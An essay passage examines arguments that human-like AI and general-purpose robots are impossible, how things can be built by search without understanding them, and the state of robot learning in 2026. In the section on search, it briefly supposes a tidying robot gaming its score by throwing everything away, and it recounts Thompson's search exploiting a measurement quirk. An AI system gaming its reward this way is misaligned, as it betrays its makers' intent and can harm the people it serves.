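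Rapaport's other main reply is that engineers don't need a perfect model. Every model leaves something out, including the ones in people's heads. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability that comes from mathematical proof, but Rapaport thinks having fewer serious accidents than human drivers would be enough. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that the only way to reach the Moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

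Landgrebe and Smith answer the argument that a computer could simulate a brain because brains are physical. They are materialists themselves, and they accept that someone with the right equations and a complete record of the brain's starting state might run the simulation. But the record would have to cover roughly 10^26 particles, and nobody could measure them all. This is a good reason not to expect an exact copy of a particular person, but it gives little reason to rule out other designs, because a machine only has to fall somewhere within the range of human ability.

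Their materialism also creates a difficulty. They say that human brains respond well to situations they haven't prepared for. If brains are purely physical, then a physical system can already cope with a changing world without a complete mathematical model of it. People may still fail to work out how to build another such system, but the lack of a complete model can't be what makes it impossible.

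### Predictions that AI has overtaken

Some of the examples Landgrebe and Smith gave in 2021 of what machines would not do have since turned out to be wrong. They argued that recorded conversations could never be adequate training data and called a program that can respond spontaneously over a long conversation "unreachable". Language models trained largely on recorded text now hold long conversations on almost any subject.

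Another example was the traffic in downtown San Francisco, where birds, children and confused pedestrians can create situations that no training data contains. Waymo has sold rides there in driverless cars since 2023. The company maps the streets in advance, and its staff can advise a car remotely when it gets stuck, so this is some way from a robot that can work anywhere. But the cars do perform the task in the example, in the same city.

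In their 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith respond to such progress mainly by attacking the tests developers use to measure it. SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests whether AI systems can fix real faults in software. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it, after finding that several models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. OpenAI had also examined 138 problems a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. But some of those flaws caused the test to reject correct solutions, which would make the models look worse than they were. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a flawed test doesn't show that an ability is missing.

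Landgrebe and Smith also predict that models will fail on material unlike anything in their training data once tests are properly designed. Their essay contains some evidence against this. SWE-bench Pro, a newer test, uses private code to keep the answers out of the training data, and leading models still scored about 23% when it came out. Comparable models scored above 70% on the older test, but Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that part of the gap is due to the new tasks being longer and harder.

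Their claim about practical intelligence, the largely unconscious skill behind most of what people do, is more relevant to robots. They say machines can't acquire it because nobody could ever supply the training data. That seems too strong, since engineers can record how a skilled person's hand moves and how hard it presses, even if the person can't explain the skill. Whether they can record enough to train a robot is a practical question.

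### A proof about learning to behave like a person

Rapaport asked for a proof of impossibility, and a group of cognitive scientists, computer scientists and philosophers claim to have one. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (September 2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argued that making a human-like mind by learning from data is possible in principle but would take an unrealistic amount of time. They concluded that any AI system built in the next few decades would be a "decoy" that only looks human.

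In one thought experiment, an engineer called Dr Ingenia works under much better conditions than any real engineer. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them, and the data contain no errors. She can use any learning method, even one that hasn't been invented yet. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves like a person.

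The standard she has to meet is very low. Each situation s is a string of n ones and zeros, and in each one only some of the possible behaviours are human-like. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of human-like ones in situation s, someone guessing at random would be right with probability |B_s|/|B|. Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better:

probability of a human-like behaviour ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

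The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Her method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success meets the same condition.

Van Rooij and colleagues call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size n, such as n³. An intractable problem needs a number of steps that grows faster than any such power. For example, trying every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes 2ⁿ steps. The researchers claim that Ingenia's problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also yield fast methods for a large family of difficult problems. Nearly all computer scientists think such methods don't exist, though nobody has proved it.

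The proof works by contradiction, using a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The puzzle supplies examples that each pair a string of ones and zeros with a single digit. It guarantees that either some short, fast program always predicts the digit from the string, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, even though the two cases are very different.

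Suppose, then, that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could use it to solve the puzzle as follows:

1. Give the method the puzzle's examples, treating the strings as situations and the digits as behaviours.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this a reasonable number of times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

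When a perfect program exists, the method will probably find a program that beats guessing in at least one of the attempts, but it can't find one when no perfect program exists. The whole procedure would be fast, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast learning method exists.

### The gap in the proof

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the error is in the first step. Ingenia's method is supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the procedure gives it the puzzle's examples, which may have nothing to do with people. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on the puzzle. The proof therefore works only for a method that can learn from every source of examples that a computer could generate quickly. Computer scientists have known since the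 1980s that no fast method can do that, if their usual assumptions are right.

Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, shows the error in the proof by applying it to images. The mathematics doesn't depend on the examples being about people, so the same proof would show that no program can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, although neural networks learned to do that in 2012. It would even show that a program can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

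Human behaviour has a lot of structure that learning methods can exploit. For instance, people who play chess mostly make legal moves. The network that succeeded on ImageNet had a design suited to natural images, which gave it an advantage over a blind search. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and then show that no such advantage is enough to learn it. Guerzhoy claims to show only that the theorem doesn't rule out learning human behaviour, not that it can be learned.

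One might also repair the proof by pointing to a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable. For example, people can encrypt a message with a secret key, and no program could learn to predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy replies that this isn't a natural or interesting learning problem, because anyone can make learning impossible by choosing which data to leave out.

His objection seems decisive against the theorem as a result about human-like minds. It appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the theorem. Guerzhoy (2026) added an argument from evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. If no physical process could produce creatures with human language in a realistic time, then either their appearance on Earth was an almost unbelievable stroke of luck or computer scientists are wrong about which problems are hard.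 This is a good reply to the broad claim that making human-like minds is intractable. It is weaker against the theorem itself, which is about learning from examples of human behaviour, because evolution had no humans to imitate. But children do have humans to imitate, and with the help of the brains they inherit, they learn to behave like people from far less data than Ingenia has.

If the proof had worked, it would have applied to any builder who relied on computation, however intelligent. It would not have supported the idea that human minds in particular are too weak, and it would have counted against Brooks's suggestion that someone smarter could succeed.

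Van Rooij and colleagues expected AI systems to keep seeming human in loose tests and failing in strict ones, and today's systems do still make mistakes that people wouldn't. But Ingenia's program only has to beat random guessing. A language model that gives a sensible answer to a long question does far better than that, because nearly all strings as long as its answer are gibberish. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that intractability is about what happens as situations become ever more complex, so success at one level of complexity doesn't refute it. That is true, but it also means the theorem doesn't establish whether the situations people actually face are complex enough to cause trouble.

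A robot that does the laundry doesn't have to behave like a person. Someone could restate the theorem by replacing "human-like" behaviour with "whatever gets the clothes clean", but the gap would remain because the proof would cover every imaginable kind of laundry, including kinds in which shirts follow no pattern. Real shirts do follow patterns, such as falling when a robot drops them and stretching when it pulls them.

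## Building things without understanding how they work

Brooks suspected that living systems depend on some "juice" that everyone was missing, and he asked whether people would ever be clever enough to understand it. He was worried about building machines as well as explaining animals, but a failure to understand would rule out building them only if people must understand a solution before they can produce it. If they don't have to, they might be able to build general-purpose robots without ever working out how the finished machines do their job.

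Researchers who study early human tools have a similar disagreement. The maker of a good bow has to get many things right together, including the wood, the length and the thickness of the limbs, and people made excellent bows long before anyone had a theory of elasticity. They may have reasoned their way to good designs, or each generation may have copied the best bows it saw and kept the occasional change that helped, without knowing why.

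### An experiment with a wheel

In 2019 Maxime Derex, who studies cultural evolution, and three colleagues tested the copying explanation on university students in Lille. The students had to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a sloping track one metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions. The students worked in 14 chains of five people, and each student had five tries. Before starting, every student after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two settings and their speeds.

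Two things determine how fast the wheel goes. Weights close to the hub make it easier to set spinning because they lower its moment of inertia. Weights placed unevenly, so that the wheel's centre of mass begins high up, give it a quicker start. After their five tries, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster.

On their last try, the first students in the chains averaged 123.6 metres an hour, covering the metre in about 29 seconds. The fifth students averaged 145.7, close to the maximum of about 154. But they understood the wheel no better than the first students did, averaging 4.47 out of ten on the test compared with 4.60.

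Derex and colleagues also ran 14 chains in which students could pass on a written theory. Speeds rose about as much as before, and understanding again barely changed. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that mentioned both factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other one worse, probably because they tried fewer kinds of wheel.

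The psychologist François Osiurak suspected the test was flawed. For each pair of wheels, students could answer "no difference", and that answer was always wrong. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* explains that students who assumed all three answers were equally common would have chosen it about a third of the time. Osiurak's team in Lyon rebuilt the wheel, removed that answer and wrote longer tests. The wheels again got faster along the chains, but understanding rose too. It also rose in the team's second study, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, in which participants received only partial or degraded information from the people before them.

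In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment a third time, with 90 people in Gothenburg. They concluded that the test measures the wrong skill, because people practise building wheels but are tested on comparing them. Test scores were unrelated to how fast people's wheels were. But the theories people wrote for their successors improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels.

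These later results suggest that the students in Lille did learn something, but they don't show that understanding has to come first. If understanding and speed rise together, people may be learning from the better wheels they build. Nobody in any of the three experiments needed an accurate account of the wheel's dynamics to get close to its top speed. But the students in Lille did have useful intuitions. They mostly put the centre of mass in the middle of the wheel or towards the upper right, which was a sensible place to look among the 20,736 possible settings. The experiments therefore suggest that people with a rough idea of where to look can improve a device well beyond what they can explain.

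The wheel is an easy case, because only two factors matter and the track never changes. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that copying without understanding becomes risky when circumstances change. Its example is manioc, a root that can be poisonous unless prepared properly. Cooks have passed on the preparation for generations without knowing the reason for each step. If they had to use different materials or adapt the method to another plant, they would not know which steps they could safely skip. A robot that moves from one home to another faces changes like this constantly.

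### A circuit that nobody designed

The students in Lille could at least have learned the physics of their wheel from a textbook, but in the 1990s a computer at the University of Sussex produced a circuit that even experts struggled to explain. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Adrian Thompson (1997) describes setting the computer to search for a circuit that could distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. The circuit was supposed to output a steady five volts for one tone and zero for the other.

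Engineers would normally include a clock or another component to time the waves. Thompson's circuit had only 100 logic cells in one corner of a chip. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the waves last 0.1 and 1 millisecond, many thousands of times longer. Many people thought the task was impossible.

The chip was of a kind that software can rewire, and a string of 1,800 ones and zeros determined what each cell did and which neighbours it was connected to. The search used a genetic algorithm, a program loosely modelled on natural selection:

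1. Generate 50 random strings.
2. Load each string onto the chip, play ten half-second bursts of tone, and score the circuit by how much its average output voltage differs between the two tones.
3. Keep the best string unchanged. Make 49 new ones by combining and randomly altering strings from all 50, including the best, with higher-scoring strings getting more offspring.
4. Go back to step 2.

None of the first 50 circuits could do the task, and the best put out five volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than copy its input to its output. By generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, and after about 4,100 generations Thompson could see no more errors. The run took two to three weeks, during which he worked on another project.

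A string of 1,800 digits allows more than 10^541 different circuits, of which the computer tested about 250,000. Random guessing would have been hopeless. The search succeeded because slightly better circuits earned slightly higher scores.

The finished circuit used only 32 of the 100 cells. A few of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value. He thought they might be affecting their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. He and a colleague later found that all activity in the circuit stopped during each pulse of a tone, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending, the output depended correctly on how long it had lasted. They could not reproduce this in a simulation or with separate chips. Their best guess was that some tiny, unintended store of charge was timing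 the pulses.

To design such a circuit on paper, an engineer would need equations for the interactions between every piece of metal and silicon in it. Engineers avoid this by building chips from simple parts that affect each other only in limited ways, but that rules out any design that can't be divided into such parts. A search doesn't have this restriction, so it can find those designs too.

The experiment is weaker evidence about problems people can't solve, because telling two tones apart isn't one of them. Thompson himself says the task would be trivial with a clock.

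### Wireless chips from Princeton

A recent case, closer to ordinary engineering, comes from the design of chips that send and receive very high-frequency radio signals. The shape of the metal in these chips affects how signals pass through. According to *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, a paper from a Princeton group, engineers usually start from a familiar template and adjust it until the signals behave as they want. This takes a lot of time or experience.

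*Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (Karahan, Liu et al., 2024) describes a way to design chip components by working backwards from the desired behaviour. The researchers trained a neural network to predict how a component of a given shape would handle signals. An evolutionary algorithm then varied the shapes and kept those with the best predicted performance. The researchers had several of the designs manufactured, and the components worked. Princeton University (2025) says the designs often defy intuition while outperforming traditional chips.

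The Princeton engineers know the physics of radio waves, so they can simulate any shape of chip and check it before anyone makes it. They also know how their search works. But they have no simple explanation of why one odd shape does better than another, and they didn't need one. People who build things by search can do without much understanding of the device itself, which is different from understanding the laws that govern it or the method for finding it.

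### Learning in place of design

Most of today's AI comes from the same division of labour, which Turing proposed in his 1950 paper. He estimated that sixty programmers might write a program that could pass for an adult in conversation if they worked steadily for fifty years and threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, so he suggested writing a much simpler program, resembling the mind of a child, and teaching it.

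Turing expected to try out one "child machine", see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped his method would be faster, because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could probably think of a remedy. He also predicted that the machine's teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it. He assumed that the machine would have no legs and that its lessons would have to allow for this.

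Engineers now usually teach a neural network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next. A network with a single weight, w, is enough to show how this works. Suppose it has to predict how hard a gripper should squeeze an object, and does so by multiplying the object's weight by w. For an object that weighs 2 units, the right force is 6. If w starts at 1, the network predicts 2. Its error is the square of the difference:

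error = (2w − 6)² = (2 − 6)² = 16

The training program then works out how the error would change if w changed slightly. Here the slope is −16, which means that the error falls as w rises. The program moves w a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new w = old w − step size × slope = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8

The network now predicts 3.6, and the error has dropped to 5.76. With more steps, w gets closer to 3, which gives the right force. The program needed only an example of the right force and a rule for reducing the error, so nobody had to tell it that w should be 3.

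Large networks have billions of weights and learn from enormous numbers of examples. Training them is feasible because a method called backpropagation calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the network's error, for all the weights in a single backward pass. This shows in advance which way to move each weight, whereas the Sussex search changed digits at random and then measured whether the change had helped. Engineers can print out all the weights of a trained network and still not know how it recognises a sleeve.

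In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training computers by trial and reward, argues that methods that don't depend on researchers' understanding of a task have repeatedly beaten those that do. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, building that understanding into programs helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power, chiefly search and learning, later overtook those programs. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are too complex for people to write in by hand, and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering them.

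Brooks replied within days. He argued that human ingenuity was still just as important but was now applied to different tasks. People designed image-recognition networks to recognise an object wherever it appeared in the picture, and people collected and labelled the photographs. He was right about how much people contribute, and his reply corrects the idea that computing power does everything. But the designers still didn't have to know what distinguishes a picture of a cat from a picture of a dog. They supplied the goal, the examples and the search method, and obtained the solution by training the network.

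A person who uses a mechanical search to find a design has solved the problem, though someone might object that a solution found by a machine is not a human achievement. A problem is beyond human reach only if people would need machines that think better than they do to solve it. The desktop computer in Sussex copied, altered and scored strings of digits, and training a network requires no more thinking from the machine than that. AI systems that carry out research themselves are harder to classify.

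### What evolution's success shows

Evolution is also a search without understanding, and it produced human hands and brains. Dexterity can therefore come from a process that doesn't understand it.

The philosopher David Chalmers draws a bolder conclusion, that if evolution could produce human intelligence, people can probably produce its equal before long. Moravec likewise expected intelligent machines to follow animals as aeroplanes followed birds. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two forms of this argument. In one, evolution's success might show that the problem isn't very hard, so engineers will probably solve it in their own way. In the other, engineers could run a search similar to evolution's on fast enough computers.

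Either way, the argument depends on the assumption that evolution did not need extraordinary luck. Suppose that intelligence like ours evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Only those planets would have anyone to wonder how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. We would find that evolution had produced us whether doing so was easy or almost impossible, so our existence seems to be little evidence of how hard it was.

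Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is such weak evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. In one thought experiment, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a separate room. You wake up in one of the rooms. On one view, you should reason as though you were picked at random from the people who exist, and since you would find yourself in a room either way, heads and tails remain equally likely. On the rival view, your existence is evidence for the outcome with more people in it, so tails is a hundred times as likely as heads. On this rival view, our existence is also strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us.

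Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who holds the rival view should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't extremely hard to evolve, even if all the biological evidence pointed the other way. That is a good reason not to base a forecast on that view. Evidence that doesn't depend on which view is right would be much better.

Other animals provide some evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food, without any training. People could have existed without clever octopuses or crows, so a selection effect doesn't explain why these animals exist. Their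 abilities suggest that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce this level of intelligence.

For robots, this evidence is more useful than the evolution of human intelligence. Octopus arms and elephant trunks can handle objects of many shapes, and neither lies on the line of descent that led to human hands, so skilled handling seems to have evolved several times. But Shulman and Bostrom caution that all these animals inherited nervous systems from a common ancestor, and that inheritance might itself have been a rare stroke of luck. Humans are also the only animals that do most of the jobs a general-purpose robot would have to do. The abilities of octopuses make it less likely that dexterity is extremely hard to produce, but they don't show how much harder it would be to build a robot that can do household jobs such as laundry.

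Repeating evolution on computers would be extremely expensive. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the animals alive at any one time have about 10^25 neurons between them. A very simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. To run a billion years of evolution in a single year, a computer would therefore need this many operations per second:

10^25 neurons × 10^3 operations × 10^9 (the speed-up) = 10^37

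Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating evolution would take between 10^31 and 10^44 floating-point operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulation is. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10^16, and a machine a million times faster would still fall short of the lowest estimate by a factor of a billion. Engineers could avoid much of this computation, because a great deal of natural selection acted on traits that a robot doesn't need, such as resistance to parasites and the ability to digest food. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether such savings would reduce the computation by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

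### When a search can replace understanding

People who can't design a general-purpose robot might still be able to set up a search that finds one. How much easier this is than designing one directly depends on the problem. A search needs a measurable goal, trials that can be repeated many times, and enough computing power. If the result could hurt people, the search also needs a way to check that it is safe.

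Measuring the goal can be difficult even when everyone knows what success looks like. Thompson's early experiments failed. They recorded only whether the output voltage was above or below a threshold, which gave no credit for the small improvements that a search has to build on. He then measured the average voltage, but a quirk of the measuring equipment let useless circuits score points by passing the input straight to the output. The search got stuck on these circuits until he corrected the score. For laundry, a robot's makers can count damaged shirts. Tidying a living room is harder to score, because a robot that got points for clearing the floor could earn them by throwing everything away. The makers therefore need some understanding of the task to score it, even if the search finds a solution without any.

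Quick, inexpensive trials matter because each one provides so little information for the search. The tone circuit took roughly 250,000 tests of five seconds each. If each test had been a robot folding a shirt for two minutes, one robot running nonstop would have needed almost a year. The time and money such trials take are among the main practical problems in robotics. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that evolving intelligence in real robot bodies might take millions of years.

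More computing power can make up for slow trials if a simulation is accurate enough. This let the Princeton group search through so many shapes without making each one. Shawn Blanton, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Communications of the ACM that digital chips suit machine learning better than analogue ones partly because they are easier to simulate. But the Sussex circuit's behaviour depended on a physical detail that the simulation left out, so a search inside that simulation would never have found the circuit. A robot hand that presses on cloth also depends on details that are hard to simulate, such as friction and how fabric folds.

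### Certifying a machine that nobody understands

A design found by search can pass every test and still be hard to certify, because tests cover only some of the conditions in which it will be used. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree range of temperatures that occurred during the search, but errors appeared when he warmed the chip beyond that range with a light bulb or cooled it below by opening the laboratory windows. The best circuit also did about 7% worse when he loaded it onto a different part of the same chip. Another hundred generations of search fixed this, but nobody could have predicted from the design which changes in conditions would affect its performance.

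To fix this, he proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages. This would probably help, and engineers do something similar when they train a robot in many different rooms. But he acknowledged that no set of tests can include every combination of conditions.

Rare failures are even harder to rule out by testing. Suppose that a robot helps people out of bed, and that its makers want to show that it drops someone less than once in a million lifts. If p is the true chance of a drop, the chance of n lifts in a row without one is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below one in a million, the makers need enough successful lifts to make this chance less than 5% when p is exactly one in a million:

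(1 − 0.000001)^n < 0.05, so n must be about 3,000,000

Even if no patient were dropped, a thousand robots each doing ten lifts a day would take 300 days to complete the three million lifts needed. The result would apply only to that version of the software and to patients and bedrooms like those in the test. By contrast, an engineer who understands how a hoist supports weight can calculate its maximum load before anyone uses it.

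People do accept some things they can't explain. Regulators approve drugs without knowing exactly how they work if large trials show they are safe and effective. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still debate how they cause unconsciousness. But an anaesthetist watches the patient throughout the operation, and a household robot is much less useful if someone has to watch it all day.

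A partial explanation can sometimes be enough to trust a circuit. A test lasting a few seconds can't show whether a circuit will work for months and then suddenly malfunction. But when Thompson and his colleague analysed the tone circuit, they found that every wave of the input resets it to the same state, so a fault is very unlikely to build up over time. They established this without knowing how the circuit measured the length of a pulse.

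Engineers can also constrain a system they don't understand with limits they do understand. If a robot's arms are too weak to crush a hand, engineers can rule out that injury without understanding the robot's neural network. This would work for a robot that folds shirts, but one that lifts people out of bed has to be strong enough to hurt them.

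## What holds general-purpose robots back

Engineers can train a robot without knowing how the trained robot works, so their lack of understanding doesn't by itself explain why nobody sells one that can do the laundry in any home. People may not be clever enough to set up the right training, but the cause might also be more ordinary, such as too little data, fragile robot hands or high prices.

Other kinds of AI have advanced much faster than robotics. The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact*, from late 2026, reports that language models have helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, while robots still struggle to fold a bedsheet. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. Researchers call this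 pattern Moravec's paradox.

Moravec used evolution to explain why perception and movement, which people find easy, are hard for robots. Brooks did the same when he compared the age of movement with that of speech. People use these ancient skills without noticing any effort, whereas abstract reasoning is so recent that they are still bad at it and find it hard. Evolutionary age can't be the full explanation, though, because recognising objects is also an ancient skill, and computers learned it quickly once researchers had millions of labelled photographs. Nobody had a comparable record of what hands do, so robots may lag as much for lack of data as because the skills are ancient.

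People also find it hard to describe what their hands are doing. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called such knowledge tacit. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. Cyclists who start to fall to one side steer towards that side, and the curve pushes them upright again. If v is the speed, g the strength of gravity and θ the angle of lean, the curve that balances the bicycle has this radius:

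r = v² / (g tan θ)

To correct the same tilt at twice the speed, a cyclist needs to steer a curve only a quarter as sharp. Few cyclists could state this rule, and learning it wouldn't help anyone to ride.

A physicist can work out the rule cyclists follow to stay balanced by studying bicycles, even though cyclists can't find it by examining their own experience, so tacit knowledge is a limit on introspection rather than on intelligence. In *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg* (2025), an episode of The Investor's Podcast, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, says that we don't have good language for explaining how to tie a shoelace. The difficulty of explaining such skills was a serious obstacle when programmers had to write every rule a robot followed, but it matters less now that engineers can train a robot on examples of people doing the task.

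### Training a robot on demonstrations

The main tool for this is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, reviewed 89 works on such models and their relatives. Engineers usually train one as follows:

1. They start with a network that has already learned to connect pictures and words, mostly from material on the internet.
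2. People operate robots by remote control, while a computer records the camera images, the positions of the joints and the operators' commands.
3. A training program adjusts the network's weights until it can predict the operators' commands from the images, the joint positions and the instruction.
4. Engineers train the network further on the particular robot or task they care about.

The network predicts a short sequence of movements at a time. The model in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) outputs 30 steps, which together cover one second of movement. Each step has 21 numbers for the robot's wheeled base, torso, arms and grippers.

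Predicting the average of the demonstrations would often go wrong. If half the operators reach round the left side of a cup and half round the right, the average path goes straight into the cup. Many models avoid this with a method called flow matching. During training, the program mixes a demonstrated movement a with random noise ε, in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

x = tε + (1 − t)a

The network is given x and trained to predict ε − a, the direction from the movement to the noise. If a is 6 and ε is 2, then halfway between them x is 4 and the correct prediction is −4. To produce a new movement, the robot starts from pure noise and takes small steps opposite to the predicted direction. In this example, covering the remaining half of the distance from 4 gives 4 − 0.5 × (−4) = 6, the demonstrated movement. Depending on the starting noise, the robot can end up with the left-hand path or the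 right-hand one, but rarely the path through the cup.

Large models can compute a new sequence of movements only a few times a second, while a robot's motors may need 50 commands a second. The robot therefore carries out one sequence while the computer works on the next. A method called real-time chunking joins the two smoothly. It leaves unchanged the movements the robot will make before the new sequence is ready, and computes the rest to follow on from them.

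Models trained this way can look much more capable than they are. Several score about 98% on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks. But when researchers moved the objects slightly from their positions in training, the success rates of two well-known models fell from above 90% to zero. In another test, changing the camera angle or the robot's starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%, and Kadam and Parsa report that many models largely ignored the instruction. These models had memorised particular scenes instead of learning the task.

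### What robots could do in 2026

The best models work better in new places. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on data from about 100 homes, from other robots and from the internet, and in 2025 robots using it did long cleaning jobs in homes that were not in the training data. The model also did better when researchers moved the objects in the LIBERO benchmark, though it succeeded only 38% of the time on one set of tasks. A successor from November 2025 learned partly from its own attempts at folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, learning this way more than doubled the robot's output and roughly halved its failure rate. In April 2026 the company reported that its next model, π0.7, had folded laundry with a type of robot for which it had no training data on that task.

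Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 also transferred skills between two kinds of two-armed robot and a humanoid. Another group's model, WholeBodyVLA, completed an average of 78% of its tasks on a humanoid that had to walk, turn and squat as well as handle objects. The best rival vision-language-action model completed 56.7%.

Kadam and Parsa warn that laboratories mostly choose their own real-world tests, so their results can rarely be compared. *Action Images* (2026), a paper on controlling robots with video-generating models, still describes general robot models as limited to fairly narrow sets of tasks and weak in new environments unless they get extra training.

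The BEHAVIOR Challenge gives every team the same test, though only in simulation. A two-armed robot on wheels has to do 100 household tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. Larchenko and colleagues, who came ninth in 2026, trained a single model on 200 human demonstrations of each task and tested it on ten further versions of each. The robot's score was the fraction of a task's goals it met. The model averaged 0.392, with at least 0.75 on 13 tasks and zero on eight.

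The team also let a general-purpose language model control the robot. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, first practised each task in the simulator, where it could save the scene, retry difficult parts and compare its attempts with human demonstrations. It then wrote instructions for later copies of itself. The team didn't change its weights. On 14 tasks, with ten attempts at each, Astra averaged 0.639, while the specially trained model averaged 0.108. In separate tests during practice, Astra succeeded on eight of its 17 first attempts in layouts it hadn't seen.

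The team had picked those 14 tasks because its own model did badly on them and Astra had already done better on most of them, which biases the comparison in Astra's favor. Still, 0.639 is well above the trained model's average for all 100 tasks. Astra also had advantages it would not have in a real home. The simulation paused while Astra was processing, and the depth camera was almost perfectly accurate. A typical attempt took 17 times as long as the simulated events and cost tens of dollars. Even with Astra's help on some tasks, the team's submission fully completed only 27.3% of its attempts.

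Astra can also control physical robots. Connected to a robot arm, it taught itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, according to an Economist article that the Hindustan Times carried in late 2026. But a painting can tolerate small errors, and making one doesn't require the robot to hold anything slippery.

### Whether robots need a sense of touch

In September 2025, Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies were collecting the wrong data. Tesla was recording its workers' movements with cameras on helmets and backpacks, and the humanoid maker Figure planned to train its robots on everyday video of people. Such video shows how a hand moves, but not how hard it presses or whether an object is starting to slip.

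Brooks's evidence for the importance of touch includes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips have been numbed with an anaesthetic, and she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles with it once she has one, and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip.

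Brooks also argues that learning from raw data has always depended on more human engineering than people think. Speech recognition succeeded after engineers had divided sound into short frames and frequency bands, using techniques partly from telephone networks. Image recognition used specially designed convolutional networks, and language models receive text already divided into tokens. People had spent a long time learning to record and transmit sounds, pictures and writing, but they have no such tradition for touch. He thinks that trying to teach dexterity without one is probably an expensive mistake.

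His blog post caused a stir among roboticists. Chris Paxton, who works on AI and robotics, wrote that at least a dozen people had asked whether he agreed with it, and that he didn't (Deccan Herald, *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*). Others have raised more specific objections.

Goldberg, who shares Brooks's doubts about the timetable, thinks robots might manage without touch. For many years, surgeons who operated through robots could feel nothing through their instruments, yet they removed appendixes and sewed up wounds by watching how the tissue changed shape and inferring the forces. Goldberg told The Investor's Podcast that this is evidence that complex handling is possible with cameras alone, although interpreting the images is extremely difficult. However, the surgeons had spent their whole lives learning how the look of things relates to their feel, an experience that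 a robot trained only on video doesn't get.

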